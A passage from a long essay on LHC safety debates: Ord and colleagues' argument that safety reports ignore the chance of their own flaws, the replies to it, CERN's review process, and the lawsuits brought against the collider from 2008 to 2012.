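While Plaga had looked for a particular gap in CERN's argument, a group at Oxford asked how likely it was that the argument had a gap nobody had found. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this question in April 2008, two months before CERN's second review, in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*. People were answering fears about the LHC with calculated odds, such as 1 in 50 million for a deadly strangelet. That number matches the upper bound Dar and colleagues had derived for ten years of operation at Brookhaven, and was never an estimate for the LHC. Ord objected that people who calculated such odds were taking the physics for granted. A physicist in the 1880s who trusted Newton's mechanics would have seen no chance that an experiment could curve space and time, and would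 have been as certain as CERN's directors were.

Ord thought physicists in 2008 had less reason for confidence than their predecessors. They knew that relativity and quantum mechanics did not fit together, and they were building the LHC to learn more. His colleague Anders Sandberg agreed in *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008) that estimates based on known physics were the wrong kind, but he was unsure what the right kind would be. In a comment on Ord's post, he added that limits inferred from astronomical observations seemed less vulnerable to the criticism than limits inferred from theory. Ord and Sandberg then developed the idea with Rafaela Hillerbrand in *Probing the Improbable*, and the final version appeared in the *Journal of Risk Research* in March 2010.

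### What a reported probability leaves out

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and ¬A for its being unsound. P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The rules of probability then require that

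P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A).

The report supplies only P(X|A). In the example that Ord and colleagues use, the argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. They also think a catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put that at one in a thousand too. The total is

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-6,

a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the report had given 10^-20 instead of 10^-9, the total would still be about one in a million.

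The second term also remains when a report calls the catastrophe impossible, because P(X|A) is then zero but P(¬A) is not. CERN did something close to this. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, explained in 2007 that its officials had instructions to say that the probability was zero, not that it was very small. After John Ellis gave a talk on the LHC's safety to his colleagues in August 2008, an audience member remarked that he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability". "Absolutely," Ellis replied. Leaving out numbers kept the public from mistaking a bound for an estimate, but a statement without numbers still depends on the argument behind it.

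Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks of ordinary size, a flaw in the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than reported. But when the reported figure is one in a billion, there is hardly any room below it, so almost any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher. The correction is also tiny in absolute terms, so it matters only when the stakes are very high. It makes little difference if a 10% risk is really 10.001%, or if the chance of a house fire rises by one in a million, but an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is serious.

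### Theories, models and calculations

Risk analysts usually distinguish doubts about a model from doubts about the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues thought this distinction left out mistakes in the calculations and flaws in the underlying science, so they divided an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A theory is a general account of how things behave, such as general relativity. A model applies a theory to a particular case, and the modeller has to choose what to include. For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the modeller has to decide whether the pull of the other planets matters. The calculations work out what the model implies. A theory or model only has to be accurate enough for the question, even if it isn't true. Newton's mechanics is accurate enough for many purposes but fails for an electron in an atom.

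If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are all right, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The probability that the model is right depends on whether the theory is right, but a calculation can be correct even if its premises are wrong. If the probabilities for the theory, the model and the calculation are each 0.999, the chance that the argument fails is about 0.3%.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of a failed theory. In the 19th century he calculated from the Earth's temperature, and from how fast it conducts heat, that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, but the true figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin did not allow for heat from radioactive decay, because nobody knew radioactivity existed. Ord and colleagues add that a geologist who forgot this heat today would be making a modelling mistake.

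The model failed at Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the nuclear physics but had ignored the lithium-7 in the bomb. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, an American magazine's report on a talk by Ord, explains that high-energy neutrons turn lithium-7 into tritium and add to the supply of neutrons. The fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one man. Of the historical cases in the paper, this is the closest to the LHC, because first-rate physicists made the mistake in an experiment they knew was dangerous.

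NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. Lockheed Martin's software used Imperial units, and NASA's was written for metric ones. Other errors stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A mistake in a search routine in the standard library of the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it affected only very long lists.

The boundaries between these categories are blurred. For example, MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) blames Castle Bravo on "flawed calculations". But the distinction is useful for deciding how to check an argument. Someone who recalculated every number in the designers' model would have found no error, because the model left out the reaction entirely. Only a different model or a measurement could have revealed the mistake.

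### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues began with retractions. Journals in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research, had retracted about 6 in 100,000 articles. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. They regard a field's retraction rate as a lower limit on its rate of serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only when the flaw is substantial and someone notices it.

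To estimate how often people make mistakes in calculations, Ord and colleagues used studies of hospital drug charts. The median error rate was about 5%, and between 15% and 40% of the errors concerned the dose, so people who knew that lives depended on the answer got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time, so they proposed a rate of one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations. They also cited a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found flaws in about 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and copying.

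None of this evidence comes from physics, and Ord and colleagues allow that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. The figures also measure different things. Only 62% of the retractions between 1982 and 2002 were due to honest mistakes, and a wrongly rounded statistic seldom overturns a paper. *Judicial Review* takes the 11% to mean that one article in ten is flawed, and suggests perhaps a 1-in-10 or 1-in-100 chance that the LHC assessment is in error. But the 11% is a share of individual results, and a paper may contain dozens of them without any affecting its conclusion.

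The astronomer Mike Brotherton (2009) thought the average rate was the wrong one to use. He asked how often the very best people do a calculation, have everyone else in the field check it, spend years answering criticism, and still miss an error. He believed nobody could say, except that it happens less often than usual. But he agreed with the general warning and had an example from his own field. Someone had once estimated a one-in-a-trillion chance that a certain kind of quasar could be a strong source of radio waves. Brotherton reported five such quasars in 1998, and astronomers now know of hundreds. The calculation had relied on surveys that had not covered all the possibilities evenly.

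The collider papers are a more relevant sample. Jaffe and colleagues got a black hole estimate wrong by more than ten orders of magnitude. Dar and colleagues mistook one expected catastrophe in 500 million years for a guarantee of safety. Kent, who corrected them, had mistakenly doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds himself, and Ellis and colleagues seem to have multiplied by a factor ten times instead of nine. Brookhaven had been running its collider for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the observer selection effect. The chance of finding some error in such a paper is therefore high, but none of these errors concealed a known danger. P(¬A) should include only errors that invalidate the conclusion, and these papers are too few to show how rare such errors are.

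In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson argued that the possibility of undiscovered conceptual errors in Giddings and Mangano's paper had to be taken seriously, because papers used to judge Brookhaven's collider safe had contained such errors.

Long arguments give errors more opportunities. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step has one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake in the model or the calculation, the chance of at least one is

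1 − (1 − 10^-4)^30 ≈ 0.3%.

The 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is more than a million times the bound that the argument produced, 2 × 10^-9 a year. Even a 10^-4 chance of error in a single step would exceed that bound. However, the bound is on the chance of a disaster, and a mistake in the argument would not necessarily mean a disaster. Dar and colleagues had also chosen pessimistic values, so some steps could be moderately wrong without making the collider any more dangerous. The calculation does show that nobody was justified in quoting 2 × 10^-9 as if the argument were that reliable.

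### The numbers for the LHC

It is hard to estimate either P(¬A) or P(X|¬A), so Ord and colleagues asked how low they would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society will tolerate at most l expected deaths, and the destruction of the Earth means at least 6.5 × 10^9 of them, then P(X) must not exceed l divided by 6.5 × 10^9. Since P(X) is at least as large as the second term of the formula, it follows that

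P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10^-10 × l.

For illustration they allowed 1,000 expected deaths, which requires the product to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. Given what had happened with the Brookhaven reviews, they thought it "very bold" to suppose that P(¬A) was much lower than 10^-3. For the sake of argument they granted 10^-4, meaning that only one in 10,000 arguments of this apparent quality would have a serious error. In that case

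P(X|¬A) ≤ 1.5 × 10^-7 / 10^-4 = 0.15%.

One would have to be more than 99.8% sure that the LHC would leave the Earth intact even if the safety argument were unsound. Ord and colleagues did not see how anyone could be that sure without a further argument. The table gives the highest acceptable value of P(X|¬A) for other choices. The limit of ten deaths corresponds to Kent's guess about what most people would accept.

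| Limit on expected deaths | P(¬A) = 10^-3 | P(¬A) = 10^-4 | P(¬A) = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 650 (0.15%) | 1 in 6.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 650 |

Ord and colleagues argued that CERN's report should not be the final word, though they did not claim that the LHC is dangerous. In their view, the report alone could not justify going ahead without more work on both probabilities, the acceptable number of deaths, and the value of future generations. They wanted an interdisciplinary group to do this work because the questions go beyond theoretical physics. They expected CERN to go ahead anyway.

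Ord had been blunter at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. According to Reason, he suggested there might be a 1-in-1,000 chance of an important flaw in the theories behind the LHC, and concluded that CERN should not switch it on. In its headline, the magazine reported this as a 1-in-1,000 chance that the world would end, confusing P(¬A) with P(X). In a correction, Ord put the overall chance of disaster between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. With P(¬A) at 1 in 1,000, he must have put P(X|¬A) between 10% and 0.1%. The expected deaths then range from 650,000 down to 6,500. That range comes entirely from P(X|¬A), which Ord and colleagues considered the hardest number to estimate.

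### If the safety argument fails

A failed proof of safety is not evidence of danger. In *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, Schneier (2009) posted the abstract of the paper by Ord and colleagues on his security blog, and a reader replied with an example. If he published a paper proving that no pink unicorn would impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, he still would not have a 0.01% chance of being impaled, because pink unicorns don't exist. The weakest point of the paper by Ord and colleagues is that it offers no method for estimating P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong.

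Bayes' rule, which states how evidence should change a probability, shows what the estimate depends on. Let R mean that the reviewers declare the machine safe. The odds of a catastrophe after their report are

P(X|R) / P(¬X|R) = [P(X) / P(¬X)] × [P(R|X) / P(R|¬X)].

Here P(X) is the prior, the probability one gave the catastrophe before reading the report. The last factor, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of a "safe" verdict for a dangerous machine divided by the probability of that verdict for a harmless one. Suppose that reviewers would miss a real danger one time in 1,000. P(R|X) is then 10^-3, and since P(R|¬X) cannot exceed 1, the ratio is at least 10^-3. The report can therefore reduce the odds of catastrophe by a factor of at most 1,000, however small the probability given in it.

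The result therefore depends heavily on the prior. A prior of 1 in 1,000 falls to about one in a million after the review, or 6,500 expected deaths, while a prior of one in a million falls to one in a billion, or 6.5. After a review of this quality, the prior must be below about 1 in 6,500 to meet the limit of 1,000 expected deaths, and below about 1 in 650,000 to meet the limit of ten.

The formula of Ord and colleagues gives the same result under simple assumptions. If reviewers make mistakes equally often whether or not the machine is dangerous, and a mistake always leads them to call it safe, then P(X|¬A) equals the prior. Learning that their argument has failed therefore returns the reader to the prior, which is why the man with the unicorn need not worry. These assumptions may be too favorable to the reviewers. As Ord and colleagues note, people who want a particular answer tend to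 reach it, which would raise the chance of missing a real danger.

The same limit applies to a striking number from CERN. At the Oxford conference Michelangelo Mangano, the co-author of the white dwarf study, spoke of a probability below 10^-40. *Judicial Review* at first presents this as the chance of a disaster, but a footnote explains what Mangano meant. If the laws of nature allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes, the chance that a certain white dwarf would still exist was less than 10^-40. That is a likelihood, calculated on the assumption that Giddings and Mangano had correctly modelled how such stars collect and stop black holes. If there is one chance in 1,000 that they had not, the star's survival in a dangerous world could have a probability as high as

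10^-40 × 0.999 + 1 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-3.

Observing more white dwarfs does not guard against a mistake in the model, because the same mistake would affect the conclusion drawn from each one.

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander explained this in everyday terms, distinguishing the probability calculated in an argument from the confidence one should have after allowing for its flaws. Commenters on a web forum had used cosmic rays to put the chance of an LHC disaster as low as 1 in 10^25. Alexander thought such figures might be right if the argument was sound, but that anyone only 99% sure of its soundness could use it to lower the probability by a factor of 100 at most. The simple version of the cosmic-ray argument did have a flaw, since fast black holes produced by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth.

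Alexander also explained why some very small probabilities are trustworthy. In a lottery with a billion players, any one player's chance of winning is one in a billion. The draw may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for that player than for anyone else. The low number needs no clever argument because it is the starting point. By contrast, an election forecast of 999,999,999 in a billion starts from a prior of about 50%, and a flaw in the forecaster's model moves the probability back towards 50%.

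The LHC has no starting point as obvious as a lottery's, but a guess by the physicist Sean Carroll could help set one. In *What Will the LHC Find?* (2008), published shortly before the machine started, he listed the odds of various discoveries. He gave stable black holes that eat the Earth a probability of 10^-25%, which, if taken seriously, assumes that the safety argument is right. He also gave black holes of any kind a probability of 0.1%, which does not depend on that argument. The LHC would have to make a black hole before one could destroy the Earth, so if the failure of the safety argument would not make black holes any more likely, P(X|¬A) for this danger is at most 0.1%. That is already below the 0.15% that Ord and colleagues thought too bold.

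This is only one physicist's informal guess, and the discovery that made the safety argument fail might also make black holes more likely. The guess also doesn't meet the stricter limit of ten expected deaths. With P(¬A) at 10^-4, that limit requires P(X|¬A) to be below 1 in 65,000, so the remaining factor of 65 would have to come from reasons to think that most black holes would be harmless anyway.

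Doubts about P(X|¬A) do not simply cancel out, because the formula uses an average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. If someone thinks the right value is probably one in a billion but allows a 10% chance that it is one in 100, the average is about one in 1,000. Using a much lower value requires confidence that the higher ones are wrong. Ord and colleagues were right to ask for a reason for that confidence, though they could have looked harder for one.

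### Three arguments in succession

No argument can rule out its own failure, but another argument may still hold if it fails. Ord and colleagues therefore admired the structure of Giddings and Mangano's paper, which relies first on the decay of black holes, then on their electric charge, and finally on their growth in the Earth and in dense stars. Each argument partly covers the case in which the previous one fails, and a black hole would be dangerous only if all of them failed.

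Ord and colleagues then went back to a single P(¬A) for the whole safety case, without calculating how much the layers might help. If each of the three layers fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three fail with a probability of 10^-9. Even if the Earth's destruction were then certain, the expected deaths would be 6.5, far below the limit of 1,000. So the three layers together could meet the limit, but only if the arguments really are independent.

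They are not entirely so. Black holes would lose their mass and their charge through similar quantum processes, and a physicist who turned out to be wrong about decay might well be wrong about charge too. If the argument from charge fails half the time when the argument from decay does, the combined probability is

10^-3 × 0.5 × 10^-3 = 5 × 10^-7.

To meet the limit of 1,000 deaths, P(X|¬A) would then have to be below about 30%, which is still easy to accept.

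One in 1,000 may be too low for the first layer. A commenter on Brotherton's post cited a 2004 survey that asked physicists how likely Hawking radiation was to fail. The 15 answers had a median of 2% and a maximum of 50%. The commenter did not say how the survey chose its participants, so it is weak evidence. Replacing 0.1% with 2% raises the combined probability to 10^-5, so P(X|¬A) has to be below 1.5%, or below 0.015% to meet the limit of ten deaths.

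Sandberg applied this kind of multiplication to a claim made in court that the LHC's liquid helium coolant might detonate. In *It is hard not to write satire* (2008), he counted about seven independent arguments against it. If each has a 10^-3 chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is 10^-21, and even at 10^-2 each it is 10^-14. Both figures assume that the arguments share no weakness. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a single oversight would defeat them all, the chance that they all fail is at least one in a million. The helium is surely harmless, but a good part of that confidence comes from how implausible the claim was to begin with.

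In the same post, Sandberg wrote that he and his co-authors were "emphatically not against the LHC" and that he thought Mangano had "fixed" the black hole argument. The post is much more favorable than the paper, which calls for further analysis before anyone relies on CERN's report.

The paper ends with ways to reduce the chance of error. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, checking whether independent theories and models give the same answer, and using Calogero's red team. If a method also predicts smaller, more common accidents, analysts can compare its predictions with what has happened. Ord and colleagues thought such steps could in many cases lower the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. The comparison with smaller accidents is hardly possible for the LHC, because nobody expects a minor version of a strangelet disaster.

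### Dropping a pencil

Mangano objected strongly to Ord's talk at the Oxford conference: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." If every argument might be wrong, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, and the reasoning seems to prohibit everything. Ord answered that the reasoning should apply only to experiments that might end humanity. When Reason's correspondent, Ronald Bailey, asked him for another such experiment, Ord could not name one. Ord's answer is also somewhat circular, since Mangano denied that the LHC might end humanity.

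The paper's better reply is that nobody knows of any way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so the world is just as likely to end because someone did *not* drop it. The two risks cancel, so there is no reason to prefer either action. Carroll (2008) made a similar point in *Talking About LHC Safety*. He imagined someone who refuses to open a jar of tomato sauce because it might contain a mutated virus that will kill everyone. He added that invisible aliens might be waiting to destroy the Earth if CERN did *not* turn the LHC on.

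The cancellation is less convincing for the LHC. Physicists had published theories in which it would make black holes, and Plaga had described a strained model in which they could do harm. Nobody had a comparable model in which leaving the machine off would destroy the Earth. Sandberg similarly gave black holes a very low prior, but a far higher one than killer tomatoes, because black holes fit some theories that nobody had yet ruled out.

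On Schneier's blog, a reader named Rob Adams tried to show that the formula does not distinguish serious fears from silly ones. He invented the "pencilet", a state into which all matter will collapse if someone drops a pencil fast enough. He gave physicists a 10^-4 chance of being wrong about this, and pencilets a 10% chance of being real if they are. The product is 10^-5, and he concluded that the expected deaths run into the millions, though his figure of six billion people gives 60,000. The result is absurd because nobody has any reason to accept the 10%, which is his value for P(X|¬A). But the parody does show that the formula cannot distinguish a serious fear from a silly one by itself, because the distinction depends on the value given to P(X|¬A).

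Others rejected the whole method. Another of Schneier's readers, Carlo Graziani, compared it to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors that are mostly unknown. He thought one could sensibly argue about the risk of an asteroid impact, because past impacts have left data, but not about events that theorists had dreamed up. Crease (2016) drew the same distinction in *Unknown unknowns*, a *Physics World* column replying to another critic of the LHC. He called it folly to act on probabilities that rest only on assumed principles, without data from similar experiments.

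It is true that the formula produces no estimate until someone supplies the inputs. But CERN had to decide without a record of similar experiments, and its statement that the LHC carries no significant risk is also a judgement that goes beyond the data. Evidence from cosmic rays and old stars supports this judgement well, but the judgement is not a measured frequency. Anyone who rejects such judgements as a guide to action would also have to reject CERN's assurance.

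Ord and colleagues also considered the chance that their own paper was wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that one should take safety reports at face value after all. In their original example, the probability becomes

0.9 × 10^-9 + 0.1 × 10^-6 ≈ 10^-7,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure. This is a good answer to a reader who distrusts the method in general. It does less to answer someone who accepts the formula and disputes the inputs. If P(X|¬A) is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the corrected probability is the same as the reported one.

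## The lawsuits and the question of who should judge, 2008–2012

Trust in a safety argument should depend partly on who made it and who checked it. Physicists with a stake in the collider wrote most of CERN's safety argument and did most of the checking. Opponents asked courts in the United States, Switzerland and Germany, as well as the European Court of Human Rights, to intervene, but none heard the scientific evidence at trial.

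### How CERN organised its review

By June 2002, CERN's director-general had asked six physicists to study the safety of heavy-ion collisions at the LHC. CERN called them independent, although one of them worked there. Journalists and the public asked more questions as the collider's start approached, and in 2007 CERN's management set up a second panel, the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Its members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann. The first version of their report listed all five under CERN's Theory Division, and a revised version in September 2008 dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation. According to *The Black Hole Case*, CERN never presented this second group as independent.

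The group relied heavily on the white dwarf study by Giddings and Mangano, so Mangano had helped write both the main evidence and the report that assessed it. Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, but in 2006 CERN had approved him for a visiting position, which he held in 2009.

In May 2008 both documents went to CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises the organisation's council. A panel of five physicists examined them: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate at Utrecht, depended little on CERN for his reputation. CERN released the papers in June, after the panel had approved them, so outsiders had less than three months to study them before the machine started.

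The wording grew stronger at each stage. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance", the safety group wrote of "no conceivable danger", and the panel called the group's work "proof" that excluded any possibility of harm. Eric Johnson, the law professor who wrote *The Black Hole Case*, correctly objected that the evidence had not changed. But he was wrong to accuse the panel of misdescribing the study by citing the Sun's survival. Giddings and Mangano did use the Sun to rule out danger from electrically charged black holes, and needed white dwarfs only for neutral ones.

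In August Ellis gave a talk at CERN to provide his colleagues with "the ammunition" to reassure others. The astronomer Martin Rees had put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, and Ellis described getting a statement from him that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Other physicists used ridicule. Nima Arkani-Hamed told *The New York Times* of a minuscule chance that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up", because quantum mechanics gives almost any event a tiny probability. In a later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson pointed out that no critic had argued this way. The critics feared black holes because physicists had published theories in which the LHC would make them.

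### Insiders as judges

The best reason for relying on insiders is that few others could do the work. CERN said that half of the world's particle physicists came to it for their research, and Ellis suggested that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow Giddings and Mangano's paper. Insiders had also been willing to find fault with their own side's case, as when Giddings and Mangano conceded that the Earth's survival was not enough to prove the collider safe.

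Defenders of the LHC added that physicists love their children and would not risk their lives. Johnson replied that nobody suspected physicists of wanting to destroy the Earth, but that they might accept a higher risk than other people would. As evidence, he cited the Brookhaven committee, which he said had called a 1-in-5,000 risk "comfortable". This is unfair to the committee. The figure came from Kent, who had doubled the bound by mistake, and the committee had never declared such a risk acceptable. It had measured its safety margin from the wrong baseline, which is a sign of poor reasoning about risk rather than an unusual willingness to accept it.

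Johnson's argument about careers is better. Suppose a physicist privately doubts that the collider is safe. If she speaks out and nothing happens, people will ridicule her. If she speaks out and the project stops, her colleagues will blame her for ruining it, and she can never prove that she was right. If she keeps quiet, she loses nothing unless the collider destroys the world. Her silence is therefore weak evidence that she thinks it is safe. Johnson also compared CERN to a drug company that declares its own product safe based on the judgment of five employees, who rely on a colleague and a scientist due to take up a visiting post there. He thought this would be a scandal in medicine.

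In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". In *Judicial Review*, Johnson treats this as near-confirmation that CERN had worked towards a result it wanted. Ellis said his reason was that every new speculation led back to the cosmic-ray argument, and he agreed that people had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid. He may have meant only that he already knew the answer, but Giddings and Mangano had needed months to repair the simple form of the cosmic-ray argument.

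Even capable reviewers with no wish to hide anything can miss an elementary mistake. In 2007 a magnet built for the LHC by Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, failed violently during a test. Fermilab's director was "dumbfounded" that its engineers had overlooked a "very simple balance of forces" and that reviewers had missed the mistake in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

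### The lawsuits

Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* had helped to start the Brookhaven controversy, and Luis Sancho sued without a lawyer in the federal court in Hawaii in March 2008. In an affidavit supporting the request for an immediate halt, Sancho called himself a leading researcher in "Time Theory". Their more conventional legal argument relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires the US government to prepare an environmental impact statement before any major federal action that significantly affects the environment. They argued that the government owed the public such a statement because it had helped to pay for the LHC. Even if they had won, the Act would have required only a pause while officials wrote the statement.

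Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, about two weeks after the first beams circulated. She ruled that the court lacked jurisdiction because the American contribution was too small a part of the project to bring it under the Act. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but she saw it as a policy disagreement that belonged in the political process.

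The federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on a different ground, lack of standing. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a real injury, or a credible threat of one, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The judges considered the destruction of the Earth too speculative to count as a credible threat. They added that the US government did not control CERN, so the missing impact statement could not cause any disaster. The point about control is purely legal, but the finding that the danger was speculative comes close to a ruling on the substance, because judges can hardly reach it without some view of the evidence.

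In Europe, treaties protected CERN from the plaintiffs' lawsuits. A plaintiff named Schröter sued CERN in the district court of Zurich in June 2008, and the suit failed because CERN has immunity from legal process in Switzerland. France grants it the same immunity. In return, CERN must provide some other way of settling private disputes, such as arbitration, but Johnson knew of no opponent who had tried this. He doubted that it would help them, since CERN would control the form of the proceedings. He thought Illinois was a more promising place to sue. CERN has no immunity in American courts, and Fermilab was due to handle about an eighth of the LHC's data in Illinois, which might give the state's courts jurisdiction over CERN.

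Other opponents sued governments. They applied to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg for an interim order to stop the LHC from starting, in a case registered as *Goritschnig v. Austria*. The court refused on 29 August 2008 in a short e-mail that gave no reasons, so the refusal cannot count as a finding about jurisdiction, standing or safety.

Schröter also tried to make the German government use its membership of CERN to stop the collider from running at full power. After failing in the lower courts, she took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to accept her complaint in February 2010. The judges held that she had not explained coherently how the experiments could cause the damage she feared. They held that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough, and that the size of the supposed damage did not excuse her from explaining how it could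 happen. The court ruled on whether the complaint was adequate and did not weigh the physics.

The German ruling bears on Ord and colleagues' argument that any safety case may be wrong. Under the court's standard, a plaintiff cannot rely on that possibility alone and must also give some account of how harm would follow. In the terms of Ord and colleagues' formula, the plaintiff must address P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is unsound, as well as P(¬A), the probability that it is unsound. A specific model such as Plaga's would be a better start than a general appeal to human error.

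The administrative court in Cologne dismissed the ordinary claim against the government in January 2011, and the higher administrative court in Münster rejected the appeal in October 2012. The substantive question was whether Germany had neglected its constitutional duty to protect life. But German courts give the government wide discretion in how it fulfils this duty, so they can reject such a claim without deciding for themselves whether the LHC is safe.

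### Why the ordinary tests break down

Johnson wrote *The Black Hole Case* in 2009 to work out what a court should do if such a case ever got past these obstacles. He first had to show that a court can stop an activity merely because it is dangerous. His main precedent is a 1946 dispute in eastern Kentucky, where a coal company was removing the pillars that held up its mine. A railway feared that the slope above would slide onto its tracks. The trial judge refused to intervene, because people would die only if a train happened to be passing at the time. The appeals court reversed the decision, writing that "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

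Taken literally, that sentence would forbid railways as well as coal mines. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because everyone understood how removing the pillars could cause a landslide, and the trial judge had found some slipping probable. The LHC dispute was about whether any danger existed.

A court that wants to stop an activity before a full trial can issue a preliminary injunction, which may last for years. Under one version of the test, the plaintiff must raise "serious questions" and show that the balance of hardships tips "sharply" in their favour. A halt would idle thousands of people and delay important discoveries, but the loss of the planet would be far worse, so the second condition is always met. The decision then depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge who may have to hold a hearing within ten days cannot check the calculations. If she stops the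 machine to be safe, anyone can block research that is too complicated for a judge to follow. In November 2008, however, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* that the plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Anyone who concedes that the odds of disaster are low will find that standard very hard to meet.

Judges normally rely on expert witnesses for technical questions. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, federal judges have had to ask whether an expert's theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. Johnson thought none of these criteria would help. A test that proved Plaga right would kill everyone, so no court could use the result, and years of safe operation would not fully prove him wrong. The scientists whose acceptance counts are also the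 ones who want to run the experiment.

He pushed both points too far. Nobody can safely test the final claim that the LHC will destroy the Earth, but astronomers can measure the mass, age and magnetic field of a white dwarf, and many of them have no stake in the LHC. Other qualified people also had careers that did not depend on it, including William Unruh, a physicist in Vancouver. In a 2004 paper, he and Ralf Schützhold called the existence of Hawking radiation an open question. Critics of the LHC seized on this, but Unruh told *The New York Times* that they had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

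Johnson's third example is cost-benefit analysis. American courts often use a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. The rule requires a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss, or B < PL. If the end of the world is an infinite loss, PL is zero when P is exactly zero and infinite when P is one in a trillion. Giddings and Mangano could have meant either probability by "no risk of any significance".

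Treating the loss from a disaster as finite does not help much. Posner had found that Brookhaven's collider would lose society $100 million over ten years. Johnson raised the yearly benefit from $250 million to $350 million, lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, and got a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have forgotten that Posner doubled the loss from a disaster to allow for future lives. With the doubling, the gain is about $950 million, which still supports Johnson's point that modest changes to two guesses turn a loss into a large gain.

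The value of the loss can vary far more than that. Traditional American negligence law awards damages to surviving relatives or for suffering before death, but not for death itself. A quick end of the world would leave no survivors, so its legal cost might be zero. At the other extreme, Johnson counted six billion people for five billion years at $129,000 per year of life. The table shows what probability of catastrophe over ten years would cancel out a net benefit of $400 million, which is what Posner's estimates give if the risk is ignored.

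| How the loss is valued | Loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence law, no survivors | $0 | none, any risk is acceptable |
| Posner's estimate | $5 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^-7 |
| $5 million for each person alive | $3 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^-8 |
| All years of life until the Sun engulfs the Earth | $3.9 × 10^24 | 10^-16 |
| Infinite | infinite | 0 |

Johnson concluded that cost-benefit analysis is of little help in the case. The analysis gives no single answer, but if a court could trust an estimate of 10^-20 for the risk, the collider would pass in every row of the table except the last. The greater difficulty is therefore establishing the probability.

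Courts use risk estimates when they have them. In 1997 opponents of NASA's Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kg of plutonium, asked the federal court in Hawaii to stop its launch. The court refused, relying on estimates of costs and probabilities. CERN had published no probability that a court could use to assess the danger from black holes at the LHC.

### Judging the reviewers

Since judges cannot settle the physics, Johnson wanted them to examine how the physicists had reached their conclusion. He proposed that a court consider four possible sources of error: defects in the underlying theory, mistakes in the particular work, unconscious failings such as groupthink, and self-interest. Serious concern about any one of them could justify an injunction.

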